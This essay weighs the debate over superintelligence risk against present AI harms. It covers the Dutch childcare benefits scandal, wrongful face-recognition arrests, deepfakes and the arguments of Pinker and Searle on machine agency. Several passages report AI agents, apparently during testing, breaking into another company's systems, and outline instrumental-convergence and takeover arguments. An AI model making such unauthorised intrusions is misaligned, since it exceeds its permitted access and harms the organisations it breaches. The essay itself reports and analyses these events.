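# Do fears of superintelligent machines divert attention from the harms AI does now?

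## What the dispute is about

People who study and write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some fear superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. They believe it would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Their critics think this fear is a distraction. They argue that machines have no morals, values or will of their own, and that what matters is present harms, the ones AI systems already cause or worsen: discrimination, wrongful arrest, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and exploited labour.

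The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He announced his departure on X on 8 September. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In a passage that LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

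A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Hubinger personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10 per cent, and conceded that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Both men were warning about future systems, not the models of 2026. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Hubinger added that current models are no extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was perhaps to hack into something and damage infrastructure. Coxon fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

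Some critics replied that the number was wrong or baseless. The science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities. A reporter who asks whether the figure should be 10 per cent or 1 has already accepted that the machine is what matters and that its builders are the people to ask. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and called for many other kinds of expertise to counterbalance the technology companies. His own list of AI's risks includes job losses, energy-hungry data centres, the theft of intellectual property and the power that society's infatuation with AI gives to one industry. He also allows that malicious people might use AI to help build biological weapons. He points out that none of these risks requires a machine that could displace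 humanity.

### From Bostrom's book to the end of 2026

The dispute began long before Coxon's posts. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Ball singles out among the earlier warnings. Two years later Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

Two communities have grown up around these concerns. The AI safety community does research and advocacy to prevent failures of increasingly capable systems, including catastrophic ones; Hubinger's team belongs to it. The AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. Its members study algorithmic bias, which is systematic error in an automated system that disadvantages a group of people. They also press for accountability, which means that an identifiable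 person or body must explain a harm, repair it and face consequences. One of their best-known papers, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, sets out the risks of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

In 2023 the two communities clashed in public. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, among other works, to support their opening claim that AI poses profound risks.

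The paper's authors rejected the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). On 31 March Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), published the authors' joint reply. They traced the letter's worries to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the chief one. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, massive data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

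That last charge is partly fair. The letter doesn't mention exploited workers or scraped data. It does mention propaganda and job losses, though as questions about what people should allow to happen. The two sides agreed more about remedies than their tone suggests. The signatories asked for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits and liability for harm that AI causes, while DAIR agreed about watermarks and wanted builders to be responsible for what their products output. The charge of longtermism fits some of the signatories better than it fits Coxon, since someone who expects a catastrophe within four years need not care about distant generations to be alarmed by it.

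People never divided neatly into camps either. The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories includes the robot ethics professor Alan Winfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry's claims. When Coxon resigned three years later, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quoted Marcus as saying that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but that Coxon's account was disconcerting and plausible.

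On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Because Altman and Hassabis ran AI companies, critics had reason to ask what they stood to gain. A preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces, acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". In June an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

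In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, jointly called for three American policies to address both the current and the future harms of AI. The institute's next large petition, in autumn 2025, dealt only with superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

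By the summer of 2026 the dispute was about incidents as well as forecasts. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An AI agent uses tools to take sequences of actions, while a plain chatbot only produces text. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta admitted to break-ins by their own systems, CBS News reports. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of the most advanced work, and members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to let Congress switch off models that threaten the public.

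Coxon then resigned in September, and people held their existing positions more firmly. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the extinction story attracts investment and distracts from the damage AI is already doing. In October, Jones (2026) called this "criti-hype" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a technology is, and objected that Coxon had offered neither detail nor evidence.

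In November, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, Common Dreams reported. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down. Protesters held a March Against AI Extinction in London. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein dismissed the whole prospect: "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists." According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru returned to the theme in a CNN interview late in the year, arguing that talk of future autonomous machines and of rivalry between states draws attention away from discrimination by algorithms and the power of a few companies.

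### Four claims in one critique

Critics of the superintelligence debate usually make four claims at once.

- The agency claim: machines have no values or agency of their own, so they pose no threat of their own.
- The distraction hypothesis: attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms.
- The sales claim: talk of superintelligence serves the companies that build AI.
- The priority claim: present harms deserve to come first.

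All four arguments appear in an opinion piece that TRT World published days after the pause letter. Its author writes that language models only stitch plausible words together, and that ascribing agency to them shifts responsibility away from the companies that develop them. The author also writes that dreams of a safe superintelligence distract from pressing issues, that the letter's framing frightens people while marketing the tools it warns about, and that superintelligence should not be the dominant story now. These arguments are easy to mistake for one, but they need different kinds of support. What a machine can do without a mind is a question for philosophers and engineers. Whether attention moves from one danger to another is an empirical question, and who profits is mostly one too, while which harm to tackle first is a moral judgment.

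Each of the claims can be true while another is false. A firm that sells burglar alarms gains from stories about burglars, but burglars still exist. AI companies could likewise profit from talk of dangerous machines even if the machines really are dangerous in their own right. The sales claim would then be true and the agency claim false. Coxon's case separates the sales claim from the priority claim. Even if he is sincere and his warning costs the industry money, the people whom DAIR describes as suffering post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of AI systems may still deserve a regulator's attention first. "This is not a marketing stunt" answers only one of the four claims.

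The distraction hypothesis could likewise be true even if the sales claim were false. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems and halt advanced development until federal safety rules exist. If Congress spent a whole session passing that bill and never addressed discriminatory software, fear of superintelligence would have diverted attention from present harms without benefiting the companies. Evidence of distraction would not settle what deserves priority, either. If Hubinger's estimate were right, a newspaper might well be justified in dropping its series on biased hiring tools to cover extinction, even though this would draw its readers away from a present harm.

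The agency claim also settles less than its holders tend to suppose. In TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, the columnist denies that a language model can decide anything, since it lacks a mind. Yet he names autonomous weapons and the easier design of weapons of mass destruction as ways AI might help to end humanity, with humans to blame. If such weapons are likely enough, a government could rightly deal with them before it deals with present harms, even though no machine involved has any agency. The distraction hypothesis could also be false even if models are mindless, because reading about extinction might get people thinking about AI and so make them worry more about deepfakes and lost jobs too. Only surveys and experiments can show whether readers react that way.

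### A premise that both camps share

The two sides agree about machine morality more than they notice. Neither treats today's systems as moral agents, meaning beings that can act for moral reasons and answer for what they do, and neither expects a machine to become decent just by becoming clever. Ball reports that Hinton suspects today's AI has some awareness, and that very few cognitive scientists agree with him. But awareness is separate from morality, and the fear of superintelligence does not depend on machines being aware.

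They draw opposite conclusions from this shared premise. DAIR concludes that accountability belongs with the builders and that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides them from view. The TechCentral.ie columnist calls the Hugging Face break-in extremely bad but blames weak security and a simulation of thought that copied hacker games, not a malign intelligence. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, also starts from agents that have no feelings or ethics to restrain them, but he tells readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

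Alignment researchers have a more formal version of Futrelle's inference. It rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and on instrumental convergence, the claim that intermediate goals such as staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for very different final goals. These researchers therefore disagree with the TechCentral.ie columnist, who holds that a catastrophe requires somebody to decide on it and that a machine cannot decide. In their view, it requires only a system that is good at reaching its goals and has no reason to spare anyone in the way.

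## The case for putting present harms first

People who want to put present harms first usually begin with somebody whom a computer system has already hurt. Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, began with her own experience. She is Black, and she showed in a TED talk that face detection software didn't register her until she put on a white mask. The blog post *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* quotes her argument for ranking such failures above superintelligence. She points out that police robots, false matches with criminal suspects, and self-driving cars that lose track of pedestrians can already put lives in danger. Systems with demonstrated harms, she writes, "are more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real".

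When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked Joy Buolamwini about superintelligence as an existential risk, or "x-risk", she said the x-risk that worries her is being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She was referring to weapons that decide on their own to kill, and to slower deaths among people who lose access to health care, housing or work.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at DAIR, and Emily Bender list among AI's present harms wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They add harms to workers that seldom come up in arguments about extinction, such as management software that underpays staff and the often traumatic piecework of labelling data to keep a chatbot's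 most toxic output from the public. They call human extinction an imagined danger. The print edition ran the piece as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

*The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025) opens with a Senate forum in late 2023, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that machines will kill everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna think such numbers are fantasy, and that they let powerful people picture themselves as humanity's rescuers while ignoring threats to actual people. They then use the word "doom" for what happens to Black residents of Detroit whom police arrested after false facial recognition matches, and to teenage girls whose classmates make fake nudes of them. In another passage, quoted in Eye magazine, they remark that people who feared for humanity's future would surely be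 working to decarbonise, yet the industry keeps building larger models that use more energy.

They would also like to retire the term "AI" and ask exactly what each product automates: deciding bail or benefits, matching faces, making recommendations, transcribing speech, or producing text and pictures. This is useful because the best-documented present harms come from very different machines, some of them much simpler than a chatbot.

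Buolamwini's position is easier to defend than Hanna and Bender's because she can accept that superintelligence may come and still rank it below present harms. Hanna and Bender's "imaginary" is a forecast, and anyone who dismissed runaway machines as fantasy in 2023 has since had to account for the break-in at Hugging Face. But the harms Hanna and Bender list are real whether or not their forecast is right.

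AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decisions, rejects the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* takes both current and future risks seriously, but objects to making superintelligence, or "artificial general intelligence" (a system with broad, roughly human abilities), the sole focus of policy. It argues that once people assume such a machine is coming, they treat it as a fixed constraint on every other choice, when it ought to be one outcome that a society may promote or prevent. The paper also criticises estimates of catastrophe as falsely precise, because they are experts' personal judgments and not observed frequencies, such as how often a coin lands heads. It argues, too, that the focus on extinction only looks neutral. Nobody favours extinction, but multiplying lives by probabilities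 leaves no proper place for dignity or for rights, which, under many moral theories, cannot be traded for benefits elsewhere.

They also make an argument that should interest people who fear extinction: human rights violations may erode democracy, and a weakened democracy may fail to coordinate and so be unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI. They suspect a bias against such complicated chains of events, but concede that this needs empirical research. Their criticism of longtermism, like DAIR's, doesn't apply to people such as Hubinger who fear a catastrophe within a decade. Whether certain harm should take priority over uncertain catastrophe is a further moral question, which is easier to answer after establishing what the certain harm is.

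### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands refunds part of what working or studying parents pay for registered childcare. Low-income households can get back up to 96 per cent of the cost, and high-income households a third. The tax authorities pay in advance and calculate the final entitlement afterwards, so a family may have to return money. Poorer families receive more, so they may have to return more.

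According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch authorities adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013 to find applications likely to contain errors or fraud. The model gave each application or renewal a risk score. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores. Part of the model was self-learning, so it changed with experience without a programmer writing the changes. The authorities also kept illegal records of which Dutch citizens held a second nationality, according to a summary of an inquiry by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published by Equinet, a European network of equality bodies.

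When the model gave a family a high score, their payments stopped at once. A civil servant then reviewed the file by hand, but could not see the information behind the score and so could not have told the family why their file was under review. The authorities asked the parents for more proof that they were entitled to the money. Parents who asked what was missing or wrong often got no answer.

The official could label a parent a fraudster for even a trivial mistake. A missing signature on the contract with the nursery, or a late payment of the parent's own share, was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefits already paid and refuse any more. If a labelled parent had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000 in total, the authorities added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. Parents with that finding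 had to repay the whole sum, easily tens of thousands of euros, at once instead of in instalments. The authorities also had to show that the money they recovered covered the cost of fraud detection, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not an accusation was right.

Families fell into debt, lost jobs and homes, and in some cases broke up. Heikkilä reported for Politico on one mother, Leysner, whose ordeal lasted nine years. She became depressed and burnt out, separated from the father of her children, and at times sent her young son to school with a hole in his shoe.

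This went on for years because nobody could see all of it. The officials who used the scores couldn't see how they were produced, and parents, journalists and members of parliament couldn't get meaningful information about the model or even about its existence. The tax authorities didn't assess its effects on human rights before they started using it. Several supervisory bodies each oversaw part of the tax authorities' work, but none had binding powers over human rights. Four advisory bodies did warn the government in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could very quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The scandal reached the public in 2018, a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the cabinet fell a month later.

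Redress has been expensive and slow. In February 2026 the responsible state secretary told the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that the recovery office had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the state secretary's answers to questions from the lower house on 18 March, gives the newest detailed figures. By the end of 2025 the office had recognised 43,753 people as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, including just over €1.7 billion paid as this basic compensation.

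The recovery office has also treated many of these people badly. It initially turned away 14,805 parents whom it later recognised as victims after a full assessment, about a third of the total. Judges set it a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. At the end of 2025 it still had 8,703 unresolved objections. Around 19,000 parents had asked for further damages by March, and about 3,300 had an outcome. The government hopes to have compensated everyone by the end of 2027, more than a decade after the first warnings. Amnesty International complained in 2021 that the flat-rate payment offered nothing for the discrimination itself.

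These numbers cover everyone the authorities wronged over childcare benefits, including people the model never selected. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The harsh rules, the pressure to recover money and the official silence would have ruined families even if civil servants had picked files at random. The model selected the files for this merciless procedure and gave priority to those of foreigners. The case is therefore strong evidence that a government can use an algorithm for years without being able to account for it, but weak evidence that an algorithm can ruin tens of thousands of lives by itself.

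### Arrests, job applications, deepfakes and chatbots

In January 2020 the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. A search of 49 million photographs had matched his driving licence to a frame from a surveillance video of a theft, and he spent 30 hours in jail, as Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone* recounts. According to Bender and Hanna, the detectives admitted the mistake only when Williams held the printed frame next to his face. He sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone.

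Before that change, in February 2023, the Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff because face recognition software had matched her to footage of a car theft. She was eight months pregnant, though the person in the footage was not visibly pregnant, and she began to have contractions during her eleven hours in custody. Both she and Williams are Black, like most of the people in the known cases of false matches. Those cases are few, but Buolamwini cautions in the Masters of Scale interview that they are only "the stories we know about".

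The police conceded their error about Williams, but the best-known case in hiring still rests on allegations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its recruitment platform and every employer rejected him. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let *Mobley v. Workday* proceed on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate.

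Sexual deepfakes rarely leave any doubt that someone has been harmed. Apps that claim to "undress" the person in a photograph let pupils make pornographic images of their classmates in a few clicks. Bender and Hanna say that 99 per cent of deepfakes show women. They explain that the apps work because developers trained them on collections of internet pictures that are too large for anyone to check and contain a great deal of pornography, as well as images of child sexual abuse. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children. The reports show that the practice had moved from obscure apps to a major platform, though an investigation is not a finding against the company.

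The chatbot cases are the hardest to judge, because a suicide seldom has a single cause. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into an intense and sexualised relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. In January 2026 the company, its co-defendant Google and several families, including Garcia's, told the courts that they had agreed to settle, so no jury would decide what the chatbot had contributed. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he used the product in ways its terms forbid.

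### How nobody ends up answerable

Accountability often fails when so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it, which political theorists call the "problem of many hands". In the Dutch case, one group chose nationality as an input, the self-learning model changed in ways nobody had programmed, a civil servant acted on the score, and someone else applied the €3,000 threshold. Each could blame the next, and the consequences eventually fell on the cabinet as a whole. Mobley's case raises a similar question, because employers make the hiring decisions and Workday supplies the tools that help them screen applicants. Judge Lin's ruling on agency matters because, if a supplier can't be liable for bias in its own product, a rejected applicant may have to sue a hundred employers, none of whom built the software.

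Secrecy makes it harder to identify everyone responsible for a harm. The Dutch authorities hid their model from the public, and companies can do the same by treating their methods as trade secrets. Hanna and Bender complain that OpenAI won't even describe GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't test the company's claims about the model. Buolamwini told IEEE Spectrum that when she took her audit results to well-known technology companies, she repeatedly found that even people inside hadn't been aware of their own systems' limitations.

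Lack of notice may do more damage than secrecy, since a person who doesn't know that a machine has scored her has no reason to ask about it. The Dutch parents knew that their money had stopped but not that a model had singled them out. A rejected job applicant gets only a polite email. Even an applicant who suspects the software knows only about her own rejection, so she can't make the comparison across many applicants that would reveal discrimination. The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) makes a related point in its introduction to an interview with Buolamwini, which urges readers to think about collective harm as well as what happens to them individually.

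When a case does come to light, the people responsible can blame the machine. "The computer got it wrong" became the phrase for what happened to Williams, but the computer only returned a likely match. Detectives treated the match as proof and went to his house. *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, in The Sociological Review, argues that AI worsens what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called "institutional thoughtlessness", an organisation's inability to question its instructions or reflect on their consequences. Arendt was writing about people, long before risk scores, and an official with a rulebook can be just as thoughtless. But a family can at least read the rulebook and use it to challenge him.

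These failures reinforce one another. Few people complain if they are not notified, and without complaints no judge or journalist forces an institution to open its files. While the files stay closed, nobody can establish who made which decision, and only "the algorithm" can be blamed. Most remedies from this side of the debate try to intervene early in this sequence. Amnesty International wants a public register of the algorithms that governments use, binding assessments of their effects on human rights before and during use, and a ban on opaque models in high-risk settings such as the detection of welfare fraud. AlgorithmWatch is developing similar assessments.

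### Whether these harms are small or easily fixed

Someone who fears extinction may accept that these harms are real and still think them minor. They may argue that a few dozen wrongful arrests are terrible for the people concerned, but that societies survive them and engineers can correct a biased model once they know about it.

Part of the reply is that a bad model can do harm on a larger scale than a bad civil servant, because it applies the same error to every file it scores, while he handles only the families on his own list. The Dutch were not alone. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* lists Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia among the countries whose agencies still use AI to look for benefit fraud. According to local organisations and an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the algorithms appear to flag certain groups disproportionately.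 In Denmark and France, the designers attached higher risk to nationality or low income. Some AI systems also play a part in killing. Bender and Hanna say the Israeli military used a system called "The Gospel" in Gaza in 2023 to expand its list of targets dramatically, though they say it was far from the only factor in what followed.

People who hold this view care even more about who bears the harm. Buolamwini told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people can hardly avoid AI systems any longer, and that the failures fall disproportionately on some groups. In the Dutch scandal, parents with little money received the largest benefits and so faced the largest repayment demands, and immigrants were more likely to come under suspicion. People in that position can seldom afford a lawyer, and many had already lost the income they needed to live on while they fought the case. Amnesty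 International wrote in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) that "it is the most marginalized in society that are paying the highest price". An error that affected everyone equally would eventually have reached ministers' families too, and would probably not have lasted as long.

The critics partly accept that these harms are fixable. Buolamwini's work assumes they are, and she often cites Facebook, which deleted a billion faceprints around the time of a $650 million settlement over collecting face data. But lawyers and campaigners had to force the company to act, and people with no one to sue on their behalf can't count on that. Technical repairs have limits too. If an agency deletes nationality from a model, a postcode can stand in for it, because people of the same origin often live near one another. On 8 May, more than five years after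 the Dutch cabinet fell, NL Times (2026) reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination.

The objection is stronger on numbers. Nobody has a reliable count of wrongful arrests after face matches or of suicides in which a chatbot played a part, and the Dutch total combines people harmed by the model with people harmed by a cruel law. These cases show that the harm is real and recurring and that its victims struggle to get redress, but they do not show its overall size. Anyone ranking present harms against other dangers has to do so without that figure.

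## The case that machines have no values or agency of their own

People have given at least four different arguments that machines pose no threat of their own because they have no values or will, and some of these arguments prove much less than others.

An imaginary case makes them easier to compare. A home-care agency uses a program to plan its carers' rounds, and the managers have set it to deliver the required minutes of care for the fewest paid hours. One winter the program merges Mrs Hale's morning and evening visits into a single long one at midday, which saves an hour of driving a day because she lives at the end of a long road. The program's records hold only her address and the minutes of care she is due. She is diabetic and relies on the carers for insulin twice a day, and within a week of the change she is in hospital.

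Nobody wished Mrs Hale any harm, so there was no malice. Whether the program was an agent is less clear. In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) defines an agent, roughly, as something that can be the source of an action, and the new rota did come from the program. Moral responsibility is a separate question, because somebody may deserve blame for the rota even though nobody at the agency chose it. A human poisoner wants the harm, brings it about and deserves the blame, so people seldom need to separate malice, agency and responsibility, but in Mrs Hale's case one may be present without the others.

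### Where the drive to dominate comes from

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear intelligent machines are picturing ambitious men. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and points out that the goal itself has to come from elsewhere. Human goals came from natural selection, which is competitive, so human reasoning comes with a wish to beat rivals and amass resources. Engineers need not build that wish into machines. Pinker concludes that a robot could be far more intelligent than its makers and still have no desire to depose them. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares the fear to worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle.

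In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that animals have a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants. AI systems didn't evolve this way, so they have no such instinct unless somebody gives them one. LeCun and Zador also point out that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for mates, and that orangutans show a similar difference between the sexes. They infer that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Two species are a small sample, but they are enough for this argument, which depends only on intelligence being possible without the urge to dominate.

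Ellis Cashmore, writing in Fair Observer, describes a scenario that weakens the premise about evolution. He imagines AI systems that copy and alter themselves and compete for computing resources. People would copy the more effective versions more often, and a tendency to persist could spread without anyone programming it or any system wishing to survive. Natural selection works on bacteria without any such wish. Cashmore says that no such population of machines exists and that it probably never will, so his scenario shows only that a designed system could acquire survival behaviour by selection.

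In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker explains purpose as control guided by the gap between how things are and a goal state, so he does not deny that machines have goals. A thermostat has a purpose in this sense, and so does the care agency's program, which keeps replacing its rota with a cheaper one. He argues instead that a machine would not seek power simply because it is intelligent. Mrs Hale went to hospital even though the program did not seek power over her.

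Pinker anticipated this objection. He describes an AI that floods a town while maintaining the water level behind a dam, and calls such stories self-refuting. They assume, he says, that people are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that the machine is brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence, so an engineer couldn't forget to install them.

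Pinker's point about testing is sound for small failures. The care agency will presumably add a box for medication to its records, and the next diabetic client will be safer. Most technology improves this way, and he is right that people who write about doom tend to leave that out. But the method works only if somebody notices the error, survives it and has the power to correct it. The Dutch tax authorities, who were not especially foolish, used their risk model for years without first assessing its effects on human rights.

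Pinker's point about stupidity conflicts with his own premise that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", since intelligence no more implies a wish to be kind than a wish to conquer. A very intelligent planner might understand that the managers would hate to see Mrs Hale in hospital and still produce the cheapest rota, because it minimises cost. Pinker could answer that engineers now train machines to follow what people intend, not just what they literally say, and that a modern chatbot asked to plan the rounds might well ask about medicines. The disagreement is then about how reliably engineers can make a machine act on what it understands, which doesn't depend on where human ambition comes from.

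Pinker's reassurances about the state of AI are out of date. In 2018 he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence and doubted that the concept was coherent, but Meta's chief AI officer now says that superintelligence is arriving. Pinker also argued that a machine with a will to power would remain a "brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it. That is true, but people cooperate with machines all day, as the carers do when they drive wherever the rota requires.

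### Symbols without meaning

John Searle, the American philosopher, went further than Pinker and denied that a computer has any goals at all. His argument comes from a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions. People pass him notes in Chinese, he follows the rules for matching the characters with other characters, and he passes out replies that look fluent, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* states the general principle that symbol operations alone can't produce meaning.

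Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, made the argument about intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. In October 2014 he turned it against Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a review for The New York Review of Books. Long extracts appear in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. Together the two texts give this argument:

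1. A computer passes from one electronic state to another, and this counts as computation only because conscious people can interpret it that way.
2. Running a program is never enough by itself to give a machine beliefs or desires.
3. A real motive requires consciousness.
4. A computer therefore has no motives, and a superintelligent one couldn't set out to destroy us.

Searle illustrates the first step with a pocket calculator. When he adds two and two, the addition really takes place in his mind, whether or not anyone observes it. When the calculator does it, only electrical changes occur, which he interprets as addition. He applies this to every computer, however powerful, and writes that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

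Searle leaves open the possibility that an artificial thing could think. A 2017 post on the blog New Savanna, *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite*, quotes his comparison with an artificial heart. An artificial heart pumps blood without muscle tissue, while a computer model of a heart pumps no blood at all. An artificial brain would likewise have to reproduce whatever causes consciousness in real brains, perhaps in quite different materials. Searle's conclusion therefore covers computers that merely run programs, including all the systems in the present dispute.

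Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in their 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU". They define meaning as the relation between the form of an utterance and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the undersea cable between two castaways on separate islands. It learns which replies usually follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It manages small talk well, but when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to tell her. Bender and Koller's premise is about text alone, so it applies less clearly to an AI agent that also takes in images and the results of its own actions.

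Searle's opponents have attacked several steps in his argument. Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, agrees with Searle but notes that he doesn't directly address the idea that consciousness emerges from complex enough processing. Levine doubts that idea, because a mouse feels fear and his laptop doesn't. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had criticised in the same review, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that some things are neither in the eye of the beholder nor independent of all beholders. Floridi argued that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, and sand is never food. He said a train timetable is information in the same relational way. Searle replied that information in books and computers still depends on conscious minds.

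None of this has to be settled to judge the danger, because Searle himself concedes the important point. He accepts that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that if a computer can fly planes and drive cars, nobody need care that it isn't conscious. He insists on consciousness only for a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", since the malice would have to be real. But a computer doesn't need consciousness to crash a plane either. Bill Hibbard (2014) made this reply in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, within weeks of the review, and pointed to the effort Google was putting into making its driverless cars safe.

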